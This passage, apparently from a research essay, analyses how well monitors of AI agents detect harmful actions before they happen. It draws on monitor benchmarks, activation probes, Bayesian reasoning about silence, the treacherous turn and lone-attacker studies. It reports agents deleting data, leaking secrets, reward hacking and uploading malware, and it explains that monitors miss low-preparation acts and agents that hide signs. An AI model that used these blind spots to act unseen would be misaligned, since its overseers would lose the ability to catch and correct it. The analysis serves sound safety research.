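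The 1,000 logs come in pairs, each showing an ethical and an unethical way of doing the same task. *PreAct-Bench* scores monitors by F1, which combines the share of unethical logs that a monitor flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667. People scored 0.907, although the researchers excluded annotators who did very badly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but GPT-5-mini had also generated the logs. Three specialised safety filters scored between 0.175 and 0.261, far worse than flagging everything.

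Models' scores rose as they received more of the log, from the first 40% of the steps before the unethical act to 60%, 80% and then all of them. Sensitivity therefore increased in this test as the lead time ran out, whereas the timing formula treats it as constant. A monitor that waits for clearer evidence leaves less time for someone to respond.

*PreAct-Bench* also included preparation by design. The researchers instructed the model that wrote the unethical logs to make each step look acceptable while the steps together advanced a hidden goal. If an agent did its damage in the first step, there would be no earlier steps to show the monitor.

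### Catching the harmful step itself

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that depart from their task at one particular step, which they call the rogue step. For example, an agent might copy secrets to an outside server or delete a database. Language models wrote most of the study's material from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, drawn from agents the researchers had observed, security databases and reports of AI failures.

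The monitors judged each step before the agent carried it out. Felicia and colleagues counted an intervention as early if the first alert came at the rogue step or up to three steps later. They gave no credit for an alert before the rogue step, because they regarded it as a false alarm about innocent work. *StepShield* therefore tests whether a monitor catches the harmful act, and a high score isn't evidence that the monitor can detect preparation.

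The main results come from 108 rogue logs and 108 harmless ones, based on incident patterns the researchers had not used to develop the monitors.

| Monitor | Rogue logs flagged | Harmless logs flagged | Share of detections that were early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| 23 kinds of rule about permitted behaviour | 24% | 25% | 8% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 6% | 89% |
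| Text patterns, with unclear steps passed to the language model | 76% | 44% | 40% |

Most of the text patterns' alerts in the 86% came before the agent had done anything wrong, and their timing was no better than that of a monitor that picked a step at random. The 86% alone can therefore make the patterns seem to work better than they do. The language model usually raised its alert at the rogue step itself.

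It did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 logs, where it wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless ones and only 59% of its detections were early. Felicia and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the larger set, which made its harmless logs unusually hard for the language model, and they consider the smaller set the fairer test. Even so, the rise from 6% to 36% shows that a false alarm rate can depend heavily on which harmless examples are used.

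Three steps is also a long allowance when the harm is irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database at step seven, an alert at step eight counts as early but comes too late to save the data. In the larger set, only 34% of the language model's detections came at the rogue step or the one after it. Every log also contains at least one step after the rogue one, so none ends with the harmful act.

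The steps before the rogue one did not have to include any preparation. The researchers chose the rogue step's position at random, left at least one ordinary step before it and screened the earlier steps for detectable violations. These test cases are closer to a low-preparation action than the logs in *PASTABench* or *PreAct-Bench* are. The language model's good results suggest that checking proposed actions can work when the earlier steps give little warning. The check took less than a second per step in every setup that Felicia and colleagues timed, so it could fit into a lead time of ten seconds if software acted on the result.

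### False alarms when harm is rare

All these tests contain far more misbehaviour than real use is likely to. Felicia and colleagues calculated that if 8.1% of runs went wrong, as in their full test collection, about 60% of the language model's alerts would be genuine, compared with 9% for the text patterns. If one run in 10,000 went wrong, the same error rates would mean that only about one in 590 of the language model's alerts was genuine.

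*PreAct-Bench* used a similar rate of 8%, based on the share of malicious requests that people send to chatbots, which according to the paper isn't a measure of how often models misbehave. At this rate, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical logs. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alerts were wrong. No model met even the lenient standard of missing at most a quarter of the unethical logs and being right in at least 70% of its alerts.

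Serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer than 8% in ordinary use, as OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests. A company with millions of sessions to check would need an extremely low false alarm rate before it could let every alert stop an agent automatically.

The models in these tests are also older than the leading ones of December 2026. Newer monitors may well be more sensitive and raise fewer false alarms, but they still couldn't detect a warning sign if the agent left none.

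### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for an earlier signal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If the activations changed before a harmful action, a monitor might have more time to respond, even when the agent had done nothing unusual and hadn't written down any intention.

Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* describes three attempts to recognise a harmful action before it happens. In one, the researchers compared a normal model with a version trained to misbehave. The difference between their activations separated the two models perfectly on the original examples. But it didn't reveal anything when the normal model misbehaved, either because the researchers had written the start of a harmful answer for it or because they had put it under pressure in a simulated task. They had found a way to recognise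 the altered model, not a coming harmful action.

The researchers also wrote the first part of a harmful answer to each of 500 questions about medicine, law and security. They then tried to predict from the model's activations whether it would continue the answer or correct itself. The model corrected itself about 76% of the time, so always predicting a correction would be right that often. The best predictor was about five percentage points more accurate. When the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on another, this advantage disappeared in five of the six combinations. The harmful answer had already begun in every case, so even this small improvement came after a substantial warning sign had appeared.

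In the third attempt, Zenity Labs measured activations associated with emotions such as desperation while a model worked through a fictional story that could end in blackmail. The measure of desperation rose as the story escalated, which looked like a warning. The researchers then compared two versions of the story that were identical for the first 12,704 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The activations over those tokens were also identical, so they could not be used to predict which version would escalate.

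This last result is unsurprising, since the same model reading the same text should compute the same numbers, but it limits early warning. If an error message leads an agent to take a harmful action, no monitor could have detected that decision in the agent's activations before the message arrived. A monitor might still have detected that the agent was prone to react badly to such messages. That would help in deciding what access to give the agent, but it wouldn't predict when the agent will act.

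In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tried to predict whether an agent's next action would be a bad one. They trained versions of three model families on different amounts of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task. The agents then played a text-based game with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing a lenient grader or falsely reporting that a task was complete. At each step, a monitor based its prediction on the model's activations, the model's uncertainty about its next word and facts about the situation.

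The clearest results came from the Qwen models, which cheated explicitly in 184 of 7,322 steps. Flagging a random fifth of the steps would be expected to catch 20% of these cases. Using activations alone to flag the riskiest fifth, the monitor caught 68%, but only about one flag in 12 was correct. For a broader category of bad actions, which made up more than half of all steps, the best combination of signals caught 31%.

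Some of this success may come from recognising which version of the model was acting. One version of Qwen cheated in 45% of its steps and another in 0.3%, and the main analysis combined them. In a separate shopping task, flagging a fifth of the steps caught 17% of Qwen's bad purchases, slightly below the 20% expected by chance, though there were only 30 such purchases. Wilhelm and Kao also found no general rise in the reward-hacking signal before risky actions.

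These agents didn't need to prepare, because the game offered cheating as a single choice. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to measuring whether a monitor can foresee an action that needs little preparation. The result is only partly encouraging, because even a correct prediction gives just one step of lead time.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) places its monitor at the same late point, immediately before the agent uses a tool. The monitor reads the activations of GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B and classifies the coming action as low, medium or high risk. Looking something up is usually low risk, while logging in to a system or sending a message outside the organisation is high risk. These labels describe the kind of action, so sending an invoice to the right customer and leaking a confidential file could both be rated high risk.

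Such a monitor doesn't depend on earlier misconduct, but its lead time is only the pause before the software carries out the action. A person can't respond within a fraction of a second, so the software would have to hold the action automatically until someone reviewed it.

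## When the absence of warning signs should lower the estimated risk

A monitor is silent when it raises no alert. How reassuring that silence is depends on two probabilities. The sensitivity s is the probability that the monitor raises an alert when the threat is real, and the false alarm rate f is the probability that it raises one when there is no threat. In the timing formula, s applied to a single check of a log that already contained a sign. From here on, it covers every step from the threat to the alert, so a real threat that leaves no sign counts as a miss.

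### The odds after silence

Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent like the one that maintains the customer database, and 100 of these agents will delete the records unless someone stops them. Every company uses a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.02. The monitors will raise no alarm for about 10 of the 100 dangerous agents and 9,702 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A company whose monitor raises no alarm can therefore lower its estimate of the risk from 1% to about 0.1%.

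The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. It tells us how much more probable silence is if the threat is real than if it is not. With a false alarm rate of 0.02 and an initial risk of 1%, it has these effects:

| Sensitivity | Odds multiplied by | Risk after silence |
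|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.97% |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.02% |

The absence of warning signs should lower the estimated risk when the chance of seeing a warning sign before a harmful action (s) is well above the chance of seeing one when no harmful action is coming (f). If s and f are equal, the estimate should stay the same, and if s is below f, it should rise slightly. The same increase in s reduces the remaining risk far more when s is already high. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts that risk by about 90%, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.14 cuts it by only about 10%.

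Even if a monitor catches most misbehaviour, the absence of an alert can be weak evidence of safety when the monitor also flags nearly everything else. In the tests by Felicia and colleagues, the text patterns caught most misbehaviour but also flagged most harmless logs, so the absence of an alert would multiply the odds of misbehaviour by about 0.64. For the language model, the odds would be multiplied by about 0.05. For the rules about permitted behaviour, the absence of an alert would be no reason to lower the estimate. These figures include alerts raised after the harmful step, so they apply to whether an agent has already misbehaved, not whether it is about to.

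### One monitor, two threats

A single value of s can be misleading when a monitor is watching for several kinds of threat. Suppose that 1% of agents pose a threat that needs preparation, which the monitor detects with a probability of 0.90. Another 1% pose a low-preparation threat, for which the probability is only 0.05. The false alarm rate is still 0.02. Among 10,000 agents, the monitor would leave these unflagged:

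| | Agents | Silent monitor | Share of silent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that needs preparation | 100 | 10 | 0.10% |
| Low-preparation threat | 100 | 95 | 0.98% |
| No threat | 9,800 | 9,604 | 98.92% |

The absence of warning signs reduces the total risk from 2% to about 1.1%, and low-preparation threats make up nine tenths of what remains. If the company had tested its monitor only on threats that need preparation, it might apply the sensitivity of 0.90 to both kinds. It would then estimate the remaining risk at about 0.2%, roughly a fifth of the true figure.

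Even if the monitor caught every threat that needs preparation, the total risk would fall only from 1.08% to 0.98%.

These numbers are invented. Researchers have estimated how often lone attackers and insiders show warning signs beforehand, but AI agents may behave differently. The example shows only that the company needs to estimate sensitivity separately for each threat, and that the lowest sensitivity largely determines the remaining risk.

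### Why more silence doesn't remove the remainder

Even a long run of checks without an alarm may not greatly lower the estimated risk from low-preparation threats, because the checks may not be independent. If they were, and each had a 5% chance of exposing such an agent and a 2% chance of a false alarm about a harmless one, every silent check would multiply the odds of a threat by about 0.97. About 22 silent checks would halve those odds, and 100 would lower the risk from 1% to less than 0.05%.

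This calculation assumes that the agent keeps producing new evidence, but an agent that needs no preparation has no reason to. It does its ordinary work until it acts, and until then the monitor will raise false alarms about it as often as about any other agent.

In this case, about three in 100 of these agents leave a real sign, perhaps because they write down what they intend, and the rest of the 5% is false alarms that happen to be about a dangerous agent. The first check removes those three. The other 97 look exactly like harmless agents, so further silent checks are equally probable for both and the likelihood ratio is 1. The estimated risk from low-preparation threats therefore stays at about 0.98% after the first check, however long the monitor stays silent.

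A past absence of warning signs can also become outdated. If an engineer gives the agent permission on Friday to delete records, the previous four days without warning signs are no evidence about how it will use that permission. A year without harm is a different kind of evidence from a year without alerts, and it has its own problems.

What would help is a monitor that looks at something else, such as the proposed deletion itself.

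### When silence is suspicious

The absence of alerts raises the estimated risk only if a dangerous agent sets off fewer alerts than a harmless one. This could happen if the dangerous agent knew what the monitor looks for and avoided even the innocent behaviour that causes false alarms.

With a false alarm rate of 0.02, one silent check can raise the odds that an agent is harmful by at most about 2%, but the effect accumulates over repeated checks. A harmless agent has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 independent checks without a false alarm, while an agent that suppresses every sign is certain to do so. If 1% of agents suppressed every sign and the rest were harmless, 100 silent checks in a row would raise the probability that an agent is suppressing signs from 1% to about 7%.

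An absence of warning signs is a poor reason to accuse an agent, since some agents do routine work that never produces any. It makes more sense to compare agents only with others that do similar work.

### Absence of evidence

Philosophers have argued about the same question under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan's earliest known use to an 1895 dispute about foreign rocks found in England. Henry Howorth thought Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. If a glacier had brought them, he asked, where was the ridge of debris it should have left? The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself used missing evidence to argue that the sea had never covered the land, because it would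 have left traces in innumerable places and geologists had found very few.

Bell's two positions are consistent if missing evidence counts only where people would expect to find it. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this precise with the example of fossils. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against it, because the two statements are mathematically equivalent. But fossils seldom form and people seldom find them, so a failed search is usually very weak evidence. According to Sober, the slogan is false but close enough to the truth to be harmless in many cases.

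If a monitor's alerts are evidence of a threat, the absence of an alert must be evidence against one, even if only weak evidence. For a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.05 and a false alarm rate of 0.02, an alert multiplies the odds of a threat by 2.5, while the absence of an alert multiplies them by about 0.97.

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts that failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist, but doubts that anyone can say how strong that evidence is. If scientists search for a fossil of an intermediate form and find none, they can judge the strength of this evidence only if they know how likely they were to miss the fossil if the form did exist. That depends on where the animals lived, how their remains were preserved and where the expedition dug, and scientists will disagree about all of these. They therefore can't tell whether the animals never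 existed or they haven't looked hard enough. Everyone can agree that finding a fossil is powerful evidence, though, because nobody can find the fossil of an animal that never existed.

Of the two rates in the formula, f is easier to measure than s. A company can estimate f by running its monitor on a large amount of ordinary work, nearly all of which is harmless. Estimating s requires real threats, which are rare, or staged ones, which may contain more preparation than real ones would. Two engineers could therefore agree that the initial risk is 2% and that f is 0.02, and still disagree widely about the risk that remains when the monitor raises no warning. An engineer who believes that s is 0.90 would put it at 0.2%, while one who believes that s is 0.05 would put it at 1.9%.

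Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, adds that the absence of a sign is evidence only if someone has looked for it. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came, but not if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, because the snow would then look the same whether or not a bear had come.

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) ran into the first of these problems when it searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An initial scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.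 The second search is stronger evidence that no other incidents this severe occurred, partly because it covered more transcripts and partly because it found all four known incidents, although four cases are a small test of its sensitivity.

Brewer thinks that missing evidence can be valuable even when nobody had much chance of finding it. Some geologists infer that plate tectonics began late because certain rocks are missing from older layers. Others reply that erosion or a hotter Earth could have destroyed the rocks. On Brewer's "pragmatic view", geologists are justified in taking the gap seriously because doing so leads them to investigate assumptions like these. An engineer could likewise treat a monitor's lack of alerts as a reason to check whether the log is complete and whether the monitor can detect the threat in question. But until those checks are done, the lack of alerts doesn't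 lower the estimated risk.

### Signs that nobody recognised

Signs existed in the best-known failures of warning. According to the publisher's summary of *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes in 1941, yet the Japanese attack found the United States unprepared. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the book's foreword, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces in part, that a lack of skill in reading signals was less of a danger than "a poverty of expectations", a routine concern with a few familiar dangers.

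In a similar case in 1973, Israeli intelligence had ample information that Egypt and Syria intended to attack but let a preconception override it, according to Bar's *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (2025). Bar distinguishes such cases from "fundamental surprises", which nobody had considered possible.

These failures matter for the formula because silence usually means that no warning reached the person making the estimate. Suppose that 95% of threats leave a sign, the log records 90% of those signs, and the reader recognises 60% of the recorded signs. The overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.51. Silence then only roughly halves the odds of a threat, even though almost every threat leaves a sign.

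Decision makers can lower the figure further. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, blames major warning failures mainly on leaders' psychology, and less on analysts who missed relevant data. He thinks many of the causes are dilemmas that no reorganisation can cure. Schelling described one of them in a passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), writing that people hold back from decisive action until they are certain the moment for it has come, and by then they have usually missed their chance. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war to argue that planning around unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. A leader who acts only on unmistakable signs makes the warning system less sensitive, so the absence of a warning should reassure that leader less.

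The opposite policy of reacting to everything also has drawbacks. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the analyst's choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more as depending partly on whether the signals are independent or correlated. Several reports that all derive from one source deserve much less weight than the same number of independent reports.

Pearl Harbor is a poor model for low-preparation actions in one respect. There were warning signs to analyse, so better analysis might have raised the 60% in the example. If an AI agent can do harm without preparing, the 95% falls sharply, and even reading the log perfectly can't raise it again.

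### The treacherous turn

An AI system might also behave well because it expects people to stop it if it doesn't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a system that cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it becomes more intelligent. When it is strong enough, it begins to pursue its own goals without warning. Good test results would then be no evidence of safety, because a safe system and a dangerous one waiting until it is strong enough would both produce them.

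Bostrom warns against understanding the idea too narrowly. A system might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals, and might even malfunction to give them misplaced confidence in the next design. In another example, a system aims to make a project's sponsor happy. It does this by being helpful and making money, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before that discovery it has nothing to hide, so even a perfect lie detector would give no warning.

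A treacherous turn is not always a low-preparation action. A system might spend years secretly gathering resources, and a better monitor could in principle find the traces. But the two problems make each other worse, because an agent that already has the access it needs only has to conceal its intention.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher objects that Bostrom's argument resembles a defence of belief in God. Critics of that belief argue that apparently pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that people understand too little to judge whether the suffering is pointless. Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument similarly rules out inferring from an AI system's apparent safety that it is safe.

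Danaher sees two possible consequences. The argument may be absurd, because anyone who accepted it would have to suspect that a self-driving car was already biding its time. He compares it to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically correct but which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. The other possibility is that Bostrom is right, in which case he should be even more worried than he is and want to shut down AI research. Danaher asks whether the debate gives too much weight to scenarios that are merely possible.

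The probability argument supports a position between these conclusions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a fifth of dangerous systems could hide it perfectly. A test catches 90% of the others and never raises a false alarm. Passing the test once lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.28%. Passing it any number of times can't lower the risk below about 0.2%, because the systems that hide perfectly always pass. Testing is therefore worth doing, but the share of dangerous systems that could hide perfectly limits how far it can lower the risk. That share is close to zero for systems too simple to deceive anyone, so Danaher's suspicious driver can stop worrying.

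That share is an empirical question, which bears on another objection. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues, against two authors who predict disaster, that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. If every well-behaved system counted as a possible deceiver, no observation could count against the treacherous turn. Its supporters can answer the objection by predicting what weaker systems will do, for example that some will recognise tests and behave better in them.

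The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments that rewarded it. None arose naturally in training, although the team could easily build the behaviour in by tampering with the training data. These agents were far simpler than current AI models, so the failure is weak evidence about current models.

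*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", based on seven assessments of studies, and models' awareness of their own situation "weakly implausible". It covered models released up to mid-2025. It also warns that the most severe incidents might be undetectable once a system is in use, so monitoring may be least sensitive to the most serious threats.

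Newer models often recognise tests. Anthropic reports significant rates of such awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and adds that the model doesn't always mention it in writing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. But a treacherous turn also requires the model to have a goal worth waiting for, and Anthropic found no sign of one in its four incidents. The models were pursuing their assigned tasks and didn't try to conceal their actions.

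### A developer's argument from silence

In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible", partly because it believed the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a forum post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, identifies a similar belief as the report's most important claim. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Many of the report's later arguments then have the same form: Anthropic hasn't observed a given kind of misalignment, it probably would have if the misalignment existed, so the risk is low.

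The absence of warning signs is a legitimate reason to lower the estimated risk if the monitoring is highly sensitive. But it can't also be the evidence that models are unable to hide warning signs, because monitors would also find nothing if models could hide them. That claim needs separate support, for instance from tests in which researchers ask a model to evade a monitor and measure how often it succeeds.

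The report also distinguishes misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations from misalignment limited to specific ones. According to the forum post, Anthropic's arguments about the second kind are weaker because it would appear less often. This is the right way to handle a mixture of threats, because monitoring is not equally sensitive to all of them. After disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

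### What would this monitor have shown?

Before citing silence as a reason for confidence, people should ask what this particular monitor would have shown if this particular threat had been real. To answer, they have to name the agent, the harmful act and the access the agent already has. They can then work out which steps the agent would have had to take first, whether the log would contain them, and whether the monitor would distinguish them from ordinary work. The software company might get these answers:

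| Threat | What the monitor would have shown | What silence is worth |
|---|---|---|
| An agent without permission to delete records obtains an administrator's password and deletes them | Repeated searches for the password | A lot, if the monitor recognises such searches in tests |
| An agent with permission deletes the records | Ordinary work until the deletion | Almost nothing |
| An agent leaks records a few at a time in routine reports | Many small disclosures that resemble normal work | Unknown until someone tests the monitor on similar cases |
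| An agent does harm through an account that the log doesn't cover | Nothing | Nothing |

If nobody can estimate monitoring's sensitivity to a threat, the cautious choice is to leave the estimated risk unchanged when no warning signs appear.

Anthropic has applied a version of this test to three real incidents it studied in depth, checking which of its monitors would have caught them. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filters that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm.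 The absence of alerts from these monitors would therefore have been good evidence against the other two incidents but no evidence against this one.

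## What studies of lone attackers found about planning and leaked intentions

Police and intelligence agencies often consider lone terrorists especially hard to detect because there are no accomplices' messages to intercept. Researchers have tested this view by reconstructing what attackers did and said before their attacks. Like a lone attacker, an AI agent that already has the permissions it needs doesn't have to persuade anyone else to take part.

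Much of this research concerns leakage, which occurs when an attacker reveals to others, before the act, that they intend to do harm. Some researchers also count extreme opinions as leakage, which changes their figures substantially.

### What other people knew

Several later studies build on *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), which covers 119 people who carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. In 79% of cases, other people knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew of a specific intent to commit terrorism, and in 58%, other people knew details of the preparation.

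Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) studied the planning in more detail in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*. They ranked the 119 cases by how much information existed about the planning, kept the 43 best-documented and added 12 others. They coded 198 variables for these 55 attackers, mostly from news reports, biographies and court documents, though they also obtained police files on five Dutch cases. One researcher did all the coding, so nobody measured whether a second would have coded the cases the same way.

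Of the 55 attackers, 86% told others about their extremist convictions, and 58% led others to think they were involved in suspicious and potentially violent activities. A third said they wanted to commit some kind of attack. Only 26% disclosed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person.

Most of these attackers also appear in the earlier dataset, so the drop from 64% to 26% probably reflects a difference in definitions more than a difference in the attackers. The 64% could include a man whose sister knew he intended to commit an act of terrorism, even if he never told her whom he meant to attack.

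The 64% figure also doesn't show how many lone attackers had help, because a friend can know about a plan without helping with it. Schuurman and colleagues found that 29% of their attackers had help with preparation and 16% had help with planning. JISS (2025), an Israeli security institute, therefore goes too far in taking the 64% figure to mean that lone attackers rarely act completely on their own.

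*Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016) uses data from the Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project on 120 attackers from across Europe, some of whom worked in very small cells. It reports leakage in 46% of cases and a change in behaviour, such as growing distant from relatives, in 34%. Its definition of leakage covers extreme views as well as intentions, so the closest comparison is with the 86% who told others about their convictions.

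Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose their cases. Schuurman and colleagues picked well-documented attackers, and people who talk a lot leave more for biographers and journalists to find. Ellis and Pantucci relied on public reports, which they note depend partly on what journalists thought worth investigating. Some attackers in their data may have said things that nobody published.

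The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 cases from 2000 to 2013 in which someone opened fire in a public place. Few of the shooters were terrorists, and most had a personal grievance, often about a relationship or a job. The researchers worked almost entirely from police files. Two of them coded each case independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. Of the shooters, 56% had leaked an intent to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18.

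A second FBI study, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lone Offender*, covers 52 terrorist attacks by lone offenders in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), 96% of the offenders had produced writing or videos for others to see, and 83% had been hostile or aggressive. HSToday reports that someone other than the offender knew about the planning or preparation in only a quarter of the cases.

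| What the attacker disclosed or others knew | Share of attackers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or videos meant for others | 96% | WaterISAC |
| Extremist convictions | 86% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% | Gill and colleagues |
| Specific intent to commit terrorism | 64% | Gill and colleagues |
| Details of preparation | 58% | Gill and colleagues |
| Intent to commit violence | 56% | Silver and colleagues |
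| Extreme views or an intent to act | 46% | Ellis and Pantucci |
| A wish to commit some kind of attack | 33% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| A specific intention | 26% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Planning or preparation | 25% | HSToday |

"Most attackers leak" can therefore mean that most had extreme opinions and talked about them, as several of these studies found. It is much less clear that most told anyone what they were going to do.

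### Time spent planning and preparing

Schuurman and colleagues found that at least 71% of the attackers they studied did some planning, even if it was rudimentary. Most of the activities the researchers could date began, on average, months or years before the attack or arrest. Attackers tended to talk about their convictions first, then about their intentions, and then begin most of their preparation. Threats to the intended target came later, on average about five months before the attack. The researchers conclude that police don't necessarily have to rely on last-minute signs.

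These averages probably overstate the time available. When a source gave a range, such as 6 to 12 months before the attack, Schuurman and colleagues used the earliest likely date. They also lacked dates for many cases and describe their timeline as suggestive.

An average can also combine very different attackers. In *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists*, Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman (2017) divided 33 of the 55 cases into two groups. The 23 "autonomous" attackers were well integrated into radical circles but chose to attack alone. The 10 "volatile" attackers were impulsive, often had criminal records and had never won the trust of the extremists they mixed with.

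| Average months before the attack or arrest | Autonomous | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Formed an intent to attack | 30 | 16 |
| Began preparing | 48 | 4 |
| Began planning | 10 | 4 |
| Began taking precautions against discovery | 18 | 0.1 |
| First disclosed a specific violent intent | 53 | 7 |

The two groups leaked about equally often. Among the autonomous attackers, 87% told others about their convictions, as did 90% of the volatile ones. Fewer disclosed a specific wish to attack (26% of the autonomous attackers and 40% of the volatile ones), and with only ten people in the volatile group, that difference may mean little. A monitor that relied on leakage might therefore have been about equally sensitive to both groups, but it would have had years to deal with the autonomous attackers and only months to deal with the volatile ones.

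Lindekilde and colleagues think that how deeply an attacker was involved in radical circles explains the difference in timing better than ideology or geography does, but they call their results tentative. Ideology or geography might still explain some of it, because nine of the ten volatile attackers were Islamists and many were European, while many of the autonomous ones belonged to the American far right. Weapons don't explain the difference, since about two thirds of each group acquired guns and somewhat under half of each built explosives.

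The table also shows the autonomous attackers disclosing a specific intent an average of 53 months before the attack, almost two years before they formed one. That order is impossible, so the two averages must come from different sets of people. Only six autonomous attackers disclosed a specific intent, so one or two very early disclosures could have raised the average to 53 months.

Silver and colleagues separated planning from preparing. Planning included deciding to attack and choosing a target, much of which happened in the shooter's head. Preparing meant obtaining what the attack required, such as a gun or ammunition, and other people might have noticed this. Where the researchers could work out the timing, 77% of shooters had planned for at least a week, but only 46% had prepared for that long. The stage that others could observe was therefore often shorter than the planning.

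The 77% is 26 of 34 shooters. It leaves out another 29 because their files didn't show when they began planning. If all 29 planned for less than a week, the true share would be 41%, and if all of them planned for a week or more, it would be 87%. The lower half of this range may be more plausible than the 77% suggests, because the start of planning is easier to date for a shooter who kept a journal for months than for one who decided that morning.

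### Attacks that need little preparation

How much a lone attacker has to prepare depends on what they already have. In the FBI's sample, 35% of the shooters already owned a gun and didn't seem to have bought it for the attack. Schuurman and colleagues found that attackers had obtained 47% of their firearms specifically for the attack, compared with 71% of their explosives. Building a bomb is therefore a much clearer warning sign than owning a rifle, particularly where rifles are legal and common.

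Familiarity with the target has a similar effect. Almost three quarters of the active shooters had some connection with the place they attacked, usually as a current or former employee or student. Only 14% approached their targets or watched them beforehand. Shooters with no connection to the place were significantly more likely to watch it and to research it. Silver and colleagues suspect that those with a connection had already learned what they needed to know through daily life.

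Lone attackers also have less to prepare than groups do. Schuurman and colleagues cite research on 476 terrorist incidents in the United States, in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as individuals did.

Attacks with knives or vehicles need even less preparation, since most adults can get one or the other without attracting attention. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* identified 109 edged-weapon attacks by lone actors since 1971, of which 93 took place between 2014 and 2020. The data come from several collection periods, so better recording may account for some of the rise. *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, a study of the 2019 London Bridge attack, notes that attacks with everyday objects tend to be hard to detect during planning.

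Still, an attacker with a simple weapon may have planned for a long time. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* describes the knife attack on a children's dance class in Southport, England, in which three girls died, as meticulously planned. People had referred the attacker to government programmes against violent extremism three times. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Terror in Berlin* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an Islamist used a rented van in an attack in the Tiergarten park. He had attracted attention at school, and the authorities had responded to his radicalisation but did not stop him.

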